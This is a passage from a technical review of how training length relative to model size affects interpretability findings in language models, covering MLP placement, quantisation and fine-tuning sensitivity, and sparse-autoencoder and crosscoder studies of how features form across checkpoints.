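The fixed concept library may explain part of the effect of model size. The concept module accounts for about 89% of all parameters in a model whose transformer has 10 million parameters, but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. A small model may do badly because it has to fit 33,000 concepts into few dimensions, a problem that an ordinary transformer of the same size doesn't have in this form.

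Madsen and colleagues also trained ordinary versions without the module, but they compared only their losses. The alignment result still suggests testing whether an undertrained ordinary model has directions for the same concepts as a better-trained one, but with a worse fit to human labels.

### Which layers need an MLP

Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) came closest to changing D/N alone in their experiment on layer design, *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*. They removed the MLPs from some layers and enlarged the MLPs in the others to keep the total number of parameters the same. They trained each model from scratch with MLPs in only the first, middle or last 70% of layers. If a model does badly without MLPs in certain layers, it probably needs them there.

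Their main experiments used about 20 tokens per parameter, excluding embeddings. To check whether longer training changed the result, they trained smaller models on 8.8, 17.6, 35.2 and 70.4 billion tokens. These models have 413 million parameters including embeddings (285 million without), so the range is about 21 to 170 tokens per parameter, counting embeddings. They also trained larger models, with about 1.3 billion parameters including embeddings, on 20 to 80 tokens per parameter. Like Huang and colleagues, they annealed branches of one long run instead of training from scratch for each length.

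Keeping MLPs only in the first 70% of layers made average benchmark results 0.5% to 2.6% worse than the standard design in all seven comparisons. The models therefore needed MLPs near the output both at the compute-optimal ratio and well beyond it. Keeping MLPs only in the middle layers improved the smaller model's results by 3.1% to 4.3% at every training length, but made almost no difference in the larger model, where results were between 0.7% worse and 0.1% better.

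In the smaller model, the last-70% design was ahead of the middle placement by 0.02 percentage points at twice the shortest training length. That is effectively a tie, but it means the figures don't quite support Ikeda and colleagues' conclusion that the middle placement is best for this model at every training length. In the larger model, the last-70% design was ahead at both the shortest and longest training lengths. The safest conclusion is that removing MLPs from the final layers does harm, while the ranking of the other two designs is unsettled.

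This is useful evidence about position, one of Trott's axes, but it covers only compute-optimal and overtrained models. It also comes from networks that learned to work without certain MLPs. An ordinary network might use the MLPs in those layers for something that other layers could have learned to do.

### Studies that vary width

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 five-layer models on simple children's stories. They varied the number of MLP neurons and how many could be active on each token, and kept the random seed and data order the same. A language model then described what activated each of 100 neurons and used the description to predict when the neuron would be active on new text. With 8,192 neurons per layer, these predictions were 87% accurate when only eight neurons could be active and 67% accurate without a limit, compared with 50% by chance.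 The two models had the same size and training text, so the difference comes from the enforced sparsity.

Comparisons between models of different widths are harder to interpret because every model was trained on 4.9 billion tokens. The architecture implies about 2 million non-embedding parameters for the narrowest model and 43 million for the widest, so the number of tokens per parameter (D/N) falls from about 2,500 to 113 as width increases. Korznikov and colleagues released checkpoints from every 10% of training, and the first checkpoint of the main sparse model is at about 22 tokens per parameter. Scoring the neurons at each checkpoint, after annealing the early ones, would take little compute and show whether the neurons' clear roles appear early.

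Jha and Reagen studied how many directions a model uses as its MLPs get wider. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, trained models with 70, 130 and 250 million parameters, each with eight MLP widths. They calculated the variance λ_i of the neuron activations along each principal direction and summarised the variances in two ways:

hard rank = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²

soft rank = exp(−Σ p_i·log p_i), where p_i = λ_i/Σλ_j

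Hard rank mainly counts the directions with the most variance, while soft rank gives more weight to the many with little variance. In the 130-million-parameter model with 3,072 neurons per layer, hard rank was about 25 and soft rank about 582. Soft rank grew almost in proportion to width. Hard rank grew more slowly, but this result is uncertain because its estimated exponent in the smallest model was 0.45 ± 0.78.

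In the 130-million-parameter models, the relation between rank and width became fairly stable after about 5,000 training steps, so an undertrained model might already show it. However, the experiments did not include training the same model to completion on different amounts of text.

Evidence is lacking even though suitable training runs exist. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) includes models trained at 10, 40 and 160 tokens per parameter by its own parameter counts, and its largest model has 17.6 billion parameters. The study uses these models to predict benchmark scores. Interpretability researchers could learn a lot by applying the measurements in this section to runs like these.

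### Computation density

In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) studied 13 finished models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters and concluded that a model uses more than a small part of its network for each token, although low activation ratios seem to imply otherwise. They treated the network as a graph whose connections carry vectors, such as the information that one attention head moves between two positions. They kept the connections that carried the largest vectors, set the others to zero, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed.

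The error fell roughly in a straight line as connections were put back. It would have fallen quickly at first if a few connections accounted for most of the output. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, 30% of the connections were enough to preserve the most likely next token but not the rest of the distribution. Kervadec and colleagues define computation density as the area under this error curve, so a high density means the model needs much of its network. Average densities were moderate, but density varied widely between inputs and was higher when the model predicted rarer words.

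Inputs that needed dense computation in one model tended to need it in the others, with an average correlation of 0.48 between pairs of models. This suggests that density depends partly on the text and not just on how a model was trained. The models differ in size, data and training length, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tokens per parameter (D/N). Measuring density on annealed checkpoints from a single run would be more informative.

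Measured density might also be lower with a better way of choosing connections, since a large vector isn't necessarily important. Setting connections to zero can put the network into states it never normally enters, which makes the remaining connections look less sufficient than they are.

The results on density and activation sparsity are compatible because Kervadec and colleagues treat the whole MLP at each position as one connection, while Luo and colleagues look at individual neurons. A model could use only 8% of the neurons in every MLP and still need nearly all of its MLPs, which would make it dense by the first measure and sparse by the second.

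## Compression and fine-tuning as tests of internal difference

All the measurements so far required researchers to decide what to look for inside the network, such as active neurons, named concepts or important connections. In a cruder test that avoids this choice, researchers change all of a model's parameters slightly, for instance by storing them less precisely or training the model on something new, and measure how much worse it gets at predicting ordinary text. If two models of the same design and size respond differently to the same change, their parameters must be arranged differently, even if nobody has identified a circuit in either.

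Suppose the change moves the parameters by a vector Δ. By the end of training the loss has almost no slope left, so for small changes the damage depends on how sharply the loss curves:

rise in loss ≈ ½·Δᵀ·H·Δ = ½·‖Δ‖²·κ

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and κ is the curvature in the direction of Δ. A model with high curvature is called sharp.

However, networks that compute exactly the same function can differ in sharpness. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's bias and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights leaves its contribution unchanged, but an error of a given size in an outgoing weight then shifts the output twice as much. A difference in how models respond to compression or fine-tuning is therefore evidence about their parameters, and only indirectly about their circuits.

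### Low-precision weights

Numerical quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits and is unrelated to the quanta model. Models usually use 16 bits per weight, and reducing this to four leaves only 16 possible values. The simplest four-bit scheme divides the largest weight by 7 to get a step size, then rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of that step. If the largest weight is 0.7, the step is 0.1, and a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. With three bits, the divisor is 3 instead of 7, and the same weight becomes about 0.23. Most of the studies below use GPTQ, a more careful method that chooses the rounded weights to keep each layer's outputs close to the originals.

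*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* applies GPTQ to 20 checkpoints from each of six Pythia models, up to 206 billion training tokens. It fits the loss added by quantisation as

added loss = 0.017·D^0.5251 / (N^0.2261·P^5.4967)

where N excludes embeddings and P is the number of bits per weight.

For a model with 100 million parameters, 20 tokens per parameter means 2 billion tokens and 1,000 means 100 billion. Both amounts fall within the range of the checkpoints. At four bits per weight, the formula gives:

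- At 20 tokens per parameter: 0.017 × 76,600 / (64.4 × 2,040) ≈ 0.010 nats
- At 1,000 tokens per parameter: 0.017 × 597,000 / (64.4 × 2,040) ≈ 0.077 nats

| Bits per weight | Added loss at 20 tokens per parameter | Added loss at 1,000 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| 3 | 0.048 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 3.5 |

The damage is 7.8 times larger after the longer training at every precision. The longer training itself lowers the loss by about 0.63 nats, according to the refitted Chinchilla formula, so the overtrained model would still be better at four or three bits but far worse at two. This comparison is rough because the two formulas count parameters differently and come from different data. Even so, someone who found three-bit weights nearly harmless in the compute-optimal model would be badly wrong to expect the same of the overtrained one.

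The formula's main weakness is that it describes checkpoints from unfinished runs. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, avoided this by training a separate model for each combination of size and text, with its own complete learning-rate schedule. Their models had 30 to 220 million parameters, excluding embeddings, and trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. That covers roughly 7 to 870 tokens per parameter, so it includes undertrained and compute-optimal models as well as overtrained ones. They fitted the form

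added loss = C·(D^g / N^h)·e^(−P/c)

with g = 0.507, h = 0.344 and c = 0.59. For a model of fixed size, going from 20 to 1,000 tokens per parameter multiplies the damage by 7.3, close to the Pythia figure. The trend also appeared with two other quantisation methods.

Kumar and colleagues describe their result as approximately a power law in D/N, but the exponents on D and N differ. If a model and its training text both grow tenfold, D/N stays the same, yet the damage from rounding rises by about 45% under this formula and doubles under the Pythia one. The same rounding therefore shouldn't be expected to do equal damage to compute-optimal models of different sizes.

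More text lowers the loss by smaller and smaller amounts, while the damage from rounding keeps growing. Setting the two rates equal gives the amount of text beyond which further training makes the quantised model worse:

D_crit = (β·B·N^h·e^(P/c) / (g·C))^(1/(g+β))

Here B and β describe the loss from limited text, as in the Chinchilla formula. With the constants that Kumar and colleagues fitted to their own runs, each extra bit raises this critical amount about fivefold, so the problem is serious at three bits but unlikely to arise at eight. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) reports that even when a model is trained at low precision from the start, the error from four-bit weights and activations still grows with training tokens and shrinks with model size.

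### Tokens or the learning rate?

Both 2024 studies attributed the damage from quantisation to the amount of training text. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue that much of the damage comes from lowering the learning rate. They quantised hundreds of checkpoints from open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The clearest case is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers kept its learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens. The damage rose early in training, stayed nearly level for trillions of tokens, then rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall.

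They then trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and annealed branches at several points between 12 and 100 billion tokens. The damage was similar in all the annealed models. They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment. With the original cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually over most of the run, the damage again grew with the amount of training text. With a constant rate and a short decay, it grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow in the 160-million-parameter one.

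This is a serious revision of the 2024 laws, but the experiment doesn't show whether a compute-optimal model would have suffered less, because even the shortest annealed branch had about 75 tokens per parameter by the model's nominal size. Some effect of text also remained in the smaller model.

The learning rate could affect sharpness by limiting how curved a region training can settle in. On a curved loss ½λw², each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. If the curvature λ is above 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. A high learning rate therefore keeps training out of sharply curved regions that a lower rate would allow it to enter. Language models use more complicated optimisers, so the exact threshold may not apply to them, but Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured a rapid rise in curvature whenever they lowered the rate.

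Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) changed sharpness directly in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained models with 20 to 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens, some with an ordinary optimiser and some with sharpness-aware minimisation, which at each step calculates the gradient at a nearby point with higher loss and uses it to update the original parameters. With the ordinary optimiser and a cosine schedule, the damage from four-bit weights again grew with the amount of training text. But for a 60-million-parameter model trained on 24 billion tokens, the damage was 0.14 nats with the ordinary optimiser and 0.08 with sharpness-aware minimisation. The two models had the same size and training text, so D/N can't be the only thing that determines the damage.

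The 0.14 is also more than three times what the Pythia formula gives for a model of that size and training. Differences in method may explain some of the gap, but a formula fitted to checkpoints with a high learning rate would probably underestimate the damage to finished models.

Changing the optimiser late in training can also make a large difference to how much performance a model loses under quantisation. Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B after 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more, once with the usual optimiser and once with the sharpness-aware one. The two versions scored almost the same on benchmarks, 43.2 and 42.9, but the sharpness-aware version lost 40% less performance under four-bit quantisation. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* had proposed using quantisation damage to measure how fully a model is trained. That now looks like a poor measure, because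 the damage can differ this much between models with the same training text and nearly the same ability.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on narrower data, such as instructions with good answers. The model usually loses some of its earlier abilities in the process, which researchers call forgetting. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) reported in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that long initial training can make a model worse after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. Afterward, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions, although it had been better before fine-tuning. It performed at the level of a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

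The main comparison is between checkpoints trained on 2,300 and 3,000 tokens per parameter, based on the model's nominal size. Both are extremely overtrained, and the later one also had a lower learning rate, as Springer and colleagues acknowledge. They found no such decline in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter.

To remove the difference in learning rate, they trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, which did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained. With enough noise, longer pretraining first improved the disturbed model, then made it worse as the damage outgrew the gains. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. Even with the best fine-tuning rate for each model, longer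 pretraining eventually worsened predictions of general web text after fine-tuning on four of six tasks. These sizes and budgets give at least about 44 tokens per parameter, so this experiment, too, starts above the compute-optimal ratio.

Springer and colleagues call the trend progressive sensitivity, and derive it for a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ removes an error of σ². But noise in each layer now passes through that feature as well, which adds 2dγ²σ, where d is the network's width and γ is the size of the noise. The disturbed network's loss therefore changes by

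2dγ²·σ − σ²

so learning the feature helps only if σ is greater than 2dγ². Later features are weaker, and past some point each new one makes the disturbed network worse.

In this idealised network, all the extra sensitivity after longer training comes from new features. The earlier features don't change, so every feature found in an undertrained version would still be in an overtrained one. Kumar and colleagues speculate instead that late features build on early ones, so damage to the early ones spreads further. Tests of overall sensitivity can't distinguish these explanations or identify which features or circuits differ between two models. But their results are a good reason not to assume that a compression or editing method will work equally well after much longer training.

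Replies to Springer and colleagues have mostly put more emphasis on the learning rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned checkpoints of SmolLM3 and measured the average angle between the main directions of its residual stream before and after fine-tuning. Both the angle and the amount of forgetting stayed level for checkpoints taken while the pretraining learning rate was constant, then rose sharply for those taken after it began to fall. The larger angle matters for interpretability because it suggests that a direction found in a base model may be less likely to survive fine-tuning if the model's pretraining included this fall in the learning rate.

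Rofin and colleagues accept that their evidence is a correlation. The correlation also doesn't fully explain the controlled runs, which became more sensitive with more text even though they all ended at a learning rate of zero, possibly because a longer cosine schedule spends more steps at low rates. Watts and colleagues found that shorter annealing reduced forgetting at a fixed number of tokens, which is consistent with this explanation.

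Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pre-trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters without learning rate decay. These models had a higher loss before fine-tuning, but after it they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher, respectively, than the best models trained with decay. The benefit also appeared in a training run of 2 trillion tokens.

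The fine-tuning method also matters. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that overtraining does less damage when the switch to new data is gradual, or when some of the original text stays in the mix. The benefits of overtraining may also outweigh the harm. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), which allows models repeated attempts at each question, the best overtrained checkpoints still beat compute-optimal ones after fine-tuning. But the sensitivity itself seems real, since *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) also finds that longer training can make language models less stable under small disturbances during fine-tuning.

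### Does ablation have the same problem?

Ablation also disturbs a network, since setting an attention head's output to zero has the same effect as setting its output weights to zero, which is a change Δ to the parameters. If longer training increases the curvature of the loss in that direction, removing the head will raise the loss more even if the head's function hasn't changed. A researcher comparing the two models could easily conclude that the head had become more important.

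This is an inference from the work on rounding, noise and fine-tuning, none of which tests it. Ablation is also a much larger change than rounding, and the curvature formula becomes unreliable for large changes. Watts and colleagues found that the formula usually overestimated the damage from fine-tuning, especially in models trained on the most text.

The closest evidence comes from pruning, which permanently removes part of a network. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that recent small models, such as Llama 3.2 3B, lose performance faster at first than older, larger ones such as OPT-13B. Those models differ in size and design as well as training length, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of D/N, the ratio of training tokens to parameters. Ikeda and colleagues did vary training length, but they removed MLPs before training rather than after.

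A direct test would be to take annealed branches of one run at 20 and 200 tokens per parameter, remove the same head from each, and separately make random changes of the same size to the output weights in that layer. If the damage from both grows by the same factor between the two branches, the longer-trained model is probably just more sensitive to weight changes in general. If removing the head becomes more harmful relative to the random changes, the model probably relies on that head more. The same control would be useful in searches for the smallest circuit, measurements of the activation ratio, and other work where researchers remove components until the loss has risen by a fixed amount.

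## Features followed across checkpoints

Sparse autoencoders need a control too, because they can find readable features in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted autoencoders to the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and random versions of them. One random version was the model at step 0, before any training. For others, they replaced the trained weight matrices with random numbers of the same mean and variance, sometimes keeping the trained embeddings.

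For 100 features per autoencoder, a language model then described what activates each feature and used the description to tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones in sample text. In Pythia-6.9B, features from the trained and random networks scored about equally well. Common measures of reconstruction quality were also often similar. Scores on the token test fell to near chance only when every occurrence of a token received a new random embedding.

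A random network still gives each token much the same vector wherever it occurs, and an autoencoder can pick out that vector as a feature. Features from the random networks tended to be active on only one or a few distinct tokens. In trained networks, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, which did not happen in the random ones.

An early checkpoint is still close to its random starting point, so every claim about its features needs a comparison with a random network. Suppose an autoencoder finds thousands of describable features at 1 token per parameter and similar ones in the finished model. These might look like features the model learned early and kept, even if many were already present at step 0. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in Pythia-70M than in Pythia-6.9B, so a good score is even weaker evidence of learning in a larger model.

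The autoencoder also needs a baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with versions whose weights are partly frozen at random values, using Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The ordinary autoencoders explained more of the variance in all 30 comparisons, but they were significantly better at detecting a concept with a single feature in only 21 of 30, and at using features to change the model's behaviour in only 20 of 30. Each comparison used three random seeds, so some real differences could have gone undetected. Still, a good score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions the network uses.

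### How a crosscoder follows a feature

Separate autoencoders for separate checkpoints produce separate dictionaries, and matching their features afterwards is difficult. A crosscoder uses one list of feature activations, z, for all the checkpoints. If h_t is the model's activation vector at checkpoint t on a given token, the crosscoder computes

z = σ(Σ_t V_t·h_t + b)

h_t ≈ W_t·z + c_t

where σ is a function that leaves most entries of z at zero. Each checkpoint has its own dictionary W_t, and column w_i,t is the direction of feature i at that checkpoint. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty

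λ·Σ_t Σ_i Ω(z_i·‖w_i,t‖)

in which Ω grows with its argument and λ sets how strongly the crosscoder favours sparse descriptions.

The length of the decoder column w_i,t, called the decoder norm, measures how strongly feature i is present at checkpoint t. If the feature doesn't exist at that checkpoint, a long column would add reconstruction error and increase the penalty, so training shrinks it to near zero. A feature with decoder norms of 0, 0, 0.4, 1 and 0.7 at five checkpoints formed between the second and third, peaked at the fourth and then began to decay. The angle between a feature's columns at two checkpoints measures how far the feature has rotated.

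Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied this method to the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 checkpoints of each model, including step 0 and all 20 published checkpoints before step 10,000. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations, to check that decoder norms are a reasonable proxy for a feature's strength. The penalty could still push a faint feature to zero, making it look absent. Because all checkpoints share the same z, a feature could also appear as two if the inputs that activate it gradually change.

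### When features form

Most features follow one of two patterns. Some are present in the random network, drop suddenly and recover around step 128, then slowly fade. Others begin to form around step 1,000 and reach full strength at various later times. Starting the crosscoder at step 0 shows which features existed before training, which is part of the control that Heap and colleagues recommend.

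A typical feature's direction also changes sharply around step 1,000, becoming nearly perpendicular to what it was before. It then rotates slowly, and the final direction still resembles the one just after the change. A researcher who found a feature's direction before step 1,000 therefore couldn't use it to detect or strengthen that feature in the finished model.

Most of the later-forming features last for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) come at step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed at step 1,000 would have to survive almost to the end of training to pass 60%.

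Each Pythia training step contains about 2.1 million tokens at every model size, so the same step corresponds to very different token-to-parameter ratios across sizes. The ratios below use the parameter counts in the models' names, which are approximate totals that include embeddings.

| Step | Training tokens | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1B | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 13 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
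| 1,430 (warm-up ends) | 3 billion | 19 | 3 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 5,000 | 10 billion | 66 | 10 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 21 billion | 131 | 21 | 7.5 | 3 |
| 28,600 | 60 billion | 375 | 60 | 21 | 8.7 |
| 100,000 | 210 billion | 1,310 | 210 | 75 | 30 |

The change at step 1,000 comes before training reaches 20 tokens per parameter in both models that Ge and colleagues studied. If the token-to-parameter ratio controlled its timing, the change should have come about 43 times later in Pythia-6.9B than in Pythia-160M. The timing could instead depend on total tokens, the number of steps or the learning rate, which was still rising at step 1,000 in both models. The Pythia models share one batch size and one warm-up length, so comparing them can't separate these explanations. Features don't always take 2.1 billion tokens to form, the amount processed by step 1,000, since Anthropic's one-layer model had recognisable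 ones after 98 million.

Simple rules for classifying features gave a rough order of appearance in Pythia-6.9B. Features that respond to the previous token formed first, mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, or 0.3 to 1.5 tokens per parameter. Induction features and features sensitive to the wider context formed later, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, or 3 to 30 tokens per parameter. Some of these later features therefore appeared only after the compute-optimal point.

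This order fits the fact that induction heads depend on previous-token heads. However, the induction features formed later than 2 to 10 billion tokens, which is when specialised circuits begin to appear according to Trott's sources. The two kinds of study may be detecting different things.

More complex features tended to take longer to reach full strength. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features from Pythia-160M on a five-point scale, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of the peak. Complexity therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing. Some features appeared abruptly, while others built up gradually. This mix partly supports both the theory that undertrained models lack rare features and the theory that they have inaccurate versions of them. However, the crosscoder probably exaggerates how abruptly features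 appear, because its sparsity penalty biases it towards treating features as absent.

Ge and colleagues divide training into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase. The model first learns mainly how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which, until its loss approaches the minimum those statistics allow. Features form in the second phase. To measure how much the features overlap, they summed the dimensionalities of all the crosscoder's features, using the formula from the toy model of superposition. The total first fell, then rose to about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M.

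The rise is consistent with training reducing unnecessary overlap, as Bal's toy networks suggested, but it is weak evidence because the total depends on the dictionary. In Pythia-6.9B, the total was a smaller share of the dimensions, which Ge and colleagues think is probably because the dictionary had a third as many features.

### Features that a task depends on

A feature can be present without affecting the output, so Ge and colleagues estimated how much each feature in Pythia-160M contributed to subject-verb agreement, induction and choosing the right one of two names to complete a sentence. They then removed either the top features or all the others. In each task, a few dozen features were enough to destroy or restore performance throughout training.

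The features important for sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are" changed during training. Features for plural nouns appeared first. Features that mark a phrase like "near the desk", or the end of one, appeared later and alternated as the largest contributors. A circuit found at one checkpoint could therefore differ from a later circuit that does the same task, although both would contain interpretable features.

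Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared smaller sets of checkpoints from Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model. They estimated the effect of removing each feature from each checkpoint, then calculated what share of the feature's total effect belonged to checkpoint c:

share_c = |effect_c| / Σ_t |effect_t|

In Pythia-1B, accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from chance (about 50%) to more than 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, or 0.13 to 4 tokens per parameter. An undertrained model could therefore already do the task well, but its features still changed with further training. A feature for plural nouns that describe people had 68% of its effect at 4 billion tokens and 30% at 286 billion, while a feature for prepositions had 99% of its effect at 286 billion. Bayazit and colleagues find that such features generally become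 more abstract as training goes on.

Some features' effects don't rise or fall steadily during training. One that responds to "man" had 52% of its effect at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. Comparing only the first two checkpoints would have suggested that the model had stopped using it. Because there are no checkpoints in this comparison between 4 and 286 tokens per parameter, it can't show whether the later features formed before or after the compute-optimal point.

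OLMo-1B's accuracy on a grammar test mostly levelled off near 33 billion tokens, or about 33 per parameter, but its middle-layer activations kept changing until 3 trillion tokens. BLOOM-1B's performance levelled off at about 55 tokens per parameter, and its activations also kept changing. Representations can evidently keep changing well beyond the compute-optimal point without visibly affecting grammar performance. Some of this change may come from the falling learning rate, since the earlier checkpoints hadn't been annealed.

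### The same phases in the output

Ge and colleagues' statistical phase has a close parallel in models' predictions. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 checkpoints, including copies trained from different random seeds. The checkpoints came from Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, GPT-2 models, and two non-transformer architectures, Mamba and RWKV. The researchers compared each model's probabilities for words in natural sentences with n-gram probabilities, which depend only on how often a word follows the previous n − 1 words in the training text.

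Every model's predictions first moved towards the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, then of longer sequences, up to the study's limit of five words. When word frequency had its greatest influence, a formula combining it with five-word probability and similarity in meaning to the context explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the model's predictions. Later the influence of word frequency fell, that of five-word sequences rose, and both levelled off.

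Michaelov and colleagues trained 18 of the models themselves. These models have 130 to 169 million parameters and were trained on about 2 billion tokens each, or roughly 12 to 16 tokens per parameter. They went through all the phases while still undertrained, so models of this size don't need compute-optimal training to do so. This is evidence only about behaviour, since a transformer and a Mamba model can make similar predictions with different internal mechanisms.

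The timing of the phases is another reason not to convert steps from one suite to another. Michaelov and colleagues' own models and the GPT-2 models processed about half a million tokens per step, a quarter as many as Pythia. They generally reached each phase in fewer steps than Pythia, whereas they should have needed four times as many if total tokens determined the timing. Larger models entered the phases earlier within Pythia, but the larger of the two GPT-2 models entered them later.

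By the end of training, the larger Pythia models had moved further from simple word frequencies than the smaller ones. Their greater capacity is a more likely cause than their lower token-to-parameter ratio, because less training relative to its size should leave a model closer to those frequencies.

### Copying, translation and shared neurons

In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages. They saved 200 checkpoints, one every 185 million tokens, so the run covered about 37 billion tokens, or 22 per parameter, and ended almost exactly at the compute-optimal point. At each checkpoint they gave the model five translated words as examples and asked it to translate another.

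By 9.5 billion tokens, or 5.6 per parameter, the model repeated a word correctly 94% of the time and did well on grammar tests in six of the languages. But when it had to translate, it often copied instead, at first mainly words from the examples and later mainly the word it was supposed to translate. At around 11 billion tokens, or 6.5 per parameter, it began to correctly translate words that share no tokens between the two languages. Wrong copying then declined for the rest of the run, and translation accuracy reached 32% at the end.

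Körner and colleagues applied the model's output table to the residual stream after each layer and compared the scores of the translation and the original word to see where the two answers competed. The layers that most favoured copying stayed much the same after translation emerged, while other layers increasingly favoured the translation. A study of this model at 5 tokens per parameter would have found the copying mechanism, which was still there at 22, but missed the general translation mechanism and wrongly suggested that the model handles translation by copying.

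Multilingual models can also reorganise after the compute-optimal point. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) trained probes to identify the language of a text from BLOOM-560M's activations. At step 1,000 the probes worked well in every layer. By step 400,000, accuracy had dropped to 57% in the first layer and was also lower in the middle layers than near the output. Average accuracy across layers began to fall after about step 100,000, which is roughly 90 tokens per parameter, as BLOOM-560M processes about half a million tokens per step.

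Over the same run, neurons that responded to a concept in one language increasingly responded to it in others. When Riemenschneider and Frank used Spanish text to find the neurons for a concept and then activated them, the model produced English text about that concept, but only at checkpoints where the languages had begun to share neurons. They think limited capacity forces the model to replace separate representations with shared ones. That would explain why this process continued in BLOOM long after the point in training when Körner and colleagues' model had begun to translate, though BLOOM also has to represent many more languages.

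### How much of a layer's output is enough

All these studies describe features that a model has or uses. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, asked how much of an MLP's output the model needs. They split the output into components in four standard ways, gave each component a weight z_i between 0 and 1, and chose the weights to minimise

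loss from the change + 0.001·Σ z_i

They repeated this for four versions of the first term. One measured how accurately the weighted components reproduced the MLP's output. Another measured how well a simple linear map and the model's output stage could still read the information. A third measured how much the model's predictions changed when it continued from the altered output. The last tested whether components from an earlier checkpoint could reconstruct the final checkpoint's activations.

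The seven models were Pythia-70M, Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M, OLMo-1B and three that fill in masked words: EuroBERT-210M, EuroBERT-610M and ModernCamemBERT. The data covered eight checkpoints and six layers from each. At the median, reproducing the output took 73% of the possible total weight, while preserving the model's predictions took 6.6% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

The activations rebuilt from 6.6% of the components were almost as inaccurate as the layer's average output would have been, so the small figure doesn't show that those components hold everything the MLP does. The intervention also changed only one MLP at one position, so the other layers may have made most of its output unnecessary. A comparison with randomly initialised models would show how much of the result comes from training, but the earliest checkpoints were from step 1,000 or later.

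Of the 24 Pythia checkpoints in the main comparison, only Pythia-160M at step 1,000 comes before 20 tokens per parameter, so the results mostly cover the range from compute-optimal to heavily overtrained models. Between the first and last checkpoints, the weight needed to preserve predictions rose by 25 to 32 percentage points in the three Pythia models, but by only about 1 point in OLMo-1B. The output of each Pythia MLP may have become more useful. Longer training may also have made the models more sensitive to any disturbance, as the work on compression suggests, in which case the method would keep more components even if their roles hadn't changed.

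The effects also moved towards later layers. Bernas and colleagues placed the six sampled layers on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated their average position, weighting each layer by the size of its change in prediction. When they chose components to reproduce the MLP's output, this average moved later in six of seven models, by a median of 0.34. When they chose components for the linear map, it moved later in all seven, by a median of 0.25. When they chose components to preserve the model's own predictions, it moved later in four models and earlier in three.

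An undertrained model could therefore mislead researchers about which layers matter, but the direction of the error depends on the measurement. The study has too few early checkpoints to show whether the change comes before or after the compute-optimal point. Despite the question in its title, it also doesn't estimate when any particular concept becomes sufficient.

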